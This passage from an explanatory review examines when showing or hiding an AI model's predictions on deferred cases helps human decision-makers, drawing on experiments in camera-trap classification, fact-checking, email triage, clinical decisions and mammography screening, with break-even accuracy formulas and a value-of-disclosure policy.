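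When only some predictions are hidden, the missing ones stand out beside the visible ones, a problem that complete hiding avoids. In the clinical experiment, a designer could remove this contrast by hiding all three estimates for any patient with a deferral, but clinicians would then lose 41 mostly accurate predictions along with the 28 unreliable ones for the 23 patients affected. Showing evidence without a verdict is another form of partial hiding, but it requires a system that produces evidence people can check, and a camera-trap classifier that outputs only a score doesn't.

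The experiments gave conflicting results on whether hiding AI predictions helps skilled people more than less skilled ones. Practised fact-checkers did better without the AI's full output, while less practised ones did about equally well with or without it. Seeing wrong predictions lowered physicians' treatment accuracy by 10 points, and hiding them restored only two points. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost 18 points and recovered 13.

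Experience with AI may matter separately from skill at the task. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before recovered all nine of the points they had lost, while clinicians new to such tools recovered only three of 12. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

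## When showing the prediction should help

On deferred cases, a displayed prediction can help people where it is right and mislead them where it is wrong, so the overall effect depends partly on how often the model is right. Let q be the model's accuracy on the deferred cases, g the rise in human accuracy where the model is right, and l the fall where it is wrong. Showing the prediction raises accuracy if

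q × g > (1 − q) × l, or equivalently q > l / (g + l).

### A break-even accuracy

When Bondi and colleagues showed predictions without a deferral notice, people gained 5.1 points where the model was right and lost 8.7 where it was wrong. At those rates, showing predictions helps overall only if the model is right on more than about 63% of images (8.7 / 13.8). The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so people shown its predictions on the full set would have lost about 0.7 points (0.577 × 5.1 − 0.423 × 8.7), compared with 1.8 points in the balanced sample. Bondi and colleagues do not make this calculation, which assumes that the gain and loss on 80 selected images would hold for all 1,297. It also applies only without a notice. With one, people seem to have done slightly worse on both kinds of image when they saw the prediction, in which case showing it would not help however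 accurate the model was.

The gain and loss depend on how skilled people are as well as on how much they trust the model. The camera-trap participants seem to have adopted right and wrong predictions at the same rate. When people do this, showing predictions corrects some fraction of the cases where only the person was wrong and introduces errors in the same fraction of cases where only the model was wrong. Showing the prediction therefore helps exactly when the model is more accurate than the unaided person. On the full deferred set, the camera-trap participants would have been slightly more accurate than the model, so we would expect a small loss.

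A less accurate model can still help people who can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning. When the AI was right, they corrected about half of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong. When it was wrong, they abandoned only about a quarter of the answers they would otherwise have got right. At these rates, the AI had to be right more than about 53% of the time to help overall, and its accuracy was 60.5%.

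*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker version of this ability across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The published comparisons imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong, so advice would break even if the AI were right in 49% of cases. It was right in 77%, so advice helped overall. However, these cases had not been deferred, and a model's accuracy on deferred cases may be much closer to break-even.

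Berger and colleagues also tested a way to use a prediction without showing it. One person judges the case alone, and if their answer differs from the AI's, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This method beat showing the advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did about 10 points better than showing the advice where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If those figures carried over to deferred cases, the method would beat showing the prediction only if the AI was right on more than about 53% of them.

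### The value of disclosure

A single break-even figure treats all deferred cases alike, although a prediction may help on some and mislead on others. Giacchetta and colleagues work out which cases to show it on. For a case with features x, let r₀(x) be the probability that a typical person gets it wrong without the AI's information, and r₁(x) the probability with it. The value of disclosure, which they call the value of information, is

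v(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

Averaged over a set of deferred cases, this is the same quantity as q × g − (1 − q) × l.

Suppose that a designer can show the information on at most a share B of cases. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is to show it when

v(x) ≥ max(0, t),

where t is the value that only a share B of cases exceed. In words, the designer should start with the cases where disclosure helps most and stop when the budget runs out or disclosure no longer helps. The proof is short. The expected error under any policy equals the error with nothing shown, minus the total value of disclosure on the cases where the policy shows something. To minimise error, the designer picks the cases with the largest positive values. Even if showing information costs nothing, it should stay hidden wherever v(x) is negative.

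Uncertainty is a poor guide to this value because it measures how hard a case is, not how much seeing the prediction would help. Two emails might be equally hard to classify as fraudulent or legitimate. Showing the prediction is valuable if the model has detected a sign of fraud that people overlook in one email, but it may only mislead if the model is no better than chance on the other. Uncertainty is also never negative, so a policy based on it has no natural stopping point and will use its whole budget even when disclosure does harm.

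The value of disclosure is harder to measure than uncertainty, because nobody can judge the same case afresh both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated it by comparing different people's answers to the same cases. They trained a policy on these estimates and tested it on two sets of recorded human judgements. In one, people classified emails with or without a model's label. In the other, they sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, with or without a model's shortlist of likely answers.

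| Task | Nothing shown | Everything shown | Best learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emails** | 79% | 76% | 81% |
| **Images** | 77% | 85% | 86% |

The learned policy did best with a budget of 30% on emails and 90% on images. With larger budgets on emails, it showed labels where they did harm, and its accuracy fell slightly below that of showing nothing. The policy based on uncertainty never beat showing nothing on emails, and its accuracy fell steadily as its budget grew.

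The learned policy's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. For each task, its figure is the best result from nine budgets on a single test set. The email test set had only 200 messages, so the two-point gain over showing nothing is about four emails.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 people, comparing the learned policy with letting participants decide when to ask for help. On images, participants were right 80% of the time with the policy and 77% when they chose for themselves, a significant difference. On emails, they were right 82% and 83% of the time, with no significant difference. For emails where the policy would show a label, participants followed the label 85% of the time when it appeared automatically and 96% when they had asked for it. No group saw all the labels or none of them, so the studies did not test whether selective disclosure beats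 always or never showing predictions.

In both user studies, a person decided every case, including those where the model was reliable. The label was wrong in only 75 of 1,227 judgements on the emails that the policy selected for disclosure. A deferral system might have decided many of those emails itself, leaving people with cases where the prediction was much less useful.

### The case for full disclosure

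Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, concluded that a system that can decide some cases itself should show people its assessment of all the others. Their argument uses V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. It assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. It also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the designer chose what to disclose.

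If V is convex, so that its graph curves upwards, showing each probability is at least as good as hiding it. Suppose a system defers equal numbers of statements rated 0.4 and 0.6. Average accuracy is the mean of V(0.4) and V(0.6) if the system shows the ratings, and V(0.5) if it hides them, because people then know only that about half the statements are true. Since V is convex, the mean is never lower than V(0.5), and the same holds for any other grouping of cases.

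V need not be convex, because a confident AI can make people stop checking, and if their effort falls far enough, they may do better with vaguer information. Agarwal and colleagues measured V by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, with a link to a web search for each statement. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o supplied the probability that each was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Even so, the estimated V was approximately convex.

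People also followed the AI too little. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often by copying the AI. The best design was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and to show people its probability on the rest. Agarwal and colleagues used V to predict the accuracy of this design and several others, then tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

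| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest** | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| **AI decides confident cases, people do not see its probability on the rest** | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| **People decide everything and see its probability** | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| **People decide everything and do not see its probability** | 67.3% | 68.9% |

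The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements. When people decided every case, showing them the AI's probabilities clearly helped, but when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left people the rest, showing them made no significant difference (p = 0.44). V was nearly flat over the remaining range of probabilities, so knowing the exact probability hardly changed people's accuracy.

This result is evidence against a large benefit from either hiding or showing the prediction. People decided fewer than half of the statements in these two designs. If hiding had raised their accuracy by three points, as it did in the camera-trap experiment when a notice was present, team accuracy would have risen by more than a point. The standard errors were about 0.2 points or less, so the experiment would probably have detected such a gain. The comparison is not exact, because the design that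 hid the AI's probabilities differed in two other ways. The AI decided a slightly wider range of statements, and people saw the average probability for the remaining statements, 57%, instead of each statement's own.

Participants were reluctant to follow the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people decided every case, while correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1. Anchoring would instead have led people to give the AI too much weight.

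The August 2026 version of the paper estimates how a newer model would change the best design. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. It may also understate the model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

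### Why the results differ

The format of the prediction is a likely reason why hiding it helped in the camera-trap experiment but not in fact-checking. The fact-checkers saw a probability. A probability of 52% shows that the AI is unsure and gives people almost no reason to favour either answer, so it conveys much of the same information as a deferral notice. In the camera-trap experiment, people saw "Animal present", a definite answer with no indication of its reliability. The practice images had also made the model look far more accurate than it was on the test images. The fact-checkers, in contrast, learned that the probabilities were calibrated, answered a question to check that they understood this, and saw the correct answer after each statement.

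The results of Giacchetta and colleagues fit this explanation, since showing a bare label hurt performance on emails and showing a shortlist helped on images. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and a shortlist of likely categories is more useful when there are 16 possible answers than when there are two. Neither the camera-trap experiment nor the fact-checking one compared a bare label with a probability.

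Whether showing the prediction helps may also depend on how much human and model errors overlap, which is how Bondi and colleagues explain the harm from predictions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the effect of AI assistance as the value of the new information it provides, minus a penalty for people's misuse of it. One kind of misuse is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though both judgements rest on the same evidence. For example, a person who thinks there may be an animal in the grass might become more confident when the model also detects one, even though the same shadow misled both.

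Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training or design can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

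It is less clear that shared errors explain the difference between camera traps and fact-checking. Bondi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between people's ratings and the model's scores, compared with 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones in the fact-checking experiment. But Bondi and colleagues averaged many people's ratings for each image, which reduces individual noise and tends to raise a correlation. Shared errors are also hard to reduce. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models' errors were positively correlated with people's, strongly so in a forecasting benchmark, and that prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.

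The two groups also had different incentives. Bondi and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, whereas the fact-checkers earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the more accurate they were, the better their chance of winning another $20. This gave them a reason to check a statement when the AI was unsure, and they spent longest on those statements. Without a comparison of payment schemes, we can't tell how much of the difference in results the incentives explain.

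### A deployed system that leaves uncertain cases unmarked

Some breast-screening clinics in Germany use software that gives radiologists no prediction when it is uncertain. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites that used Vara MG. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal". It rated another 1.5% highly suspicious and could issue an alert on these, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. It showed neither on the remaining 42% or so. Radiologists could still infer from the missing tag that the software had not confidently cleared the examination, much as they could from a deferral notice.

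With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of hiding uncertain predictions, because no group of radiologists saw them. The alerts alone led to 204 cancer diagnoses among 260,739 women, or about 0.8 per 1,000, which is most of the difference. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing whether an examination had a "normal" tag, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this statistically.

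Unlike in selective prediction, radiologists still read the examinations the system tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on unmarked ones. Examinations that the software confidently clears are probably easier to read, but radiologists may also have relaxed when they saw the tag, as the camera-trap participants may have done on images without a deferral notice.
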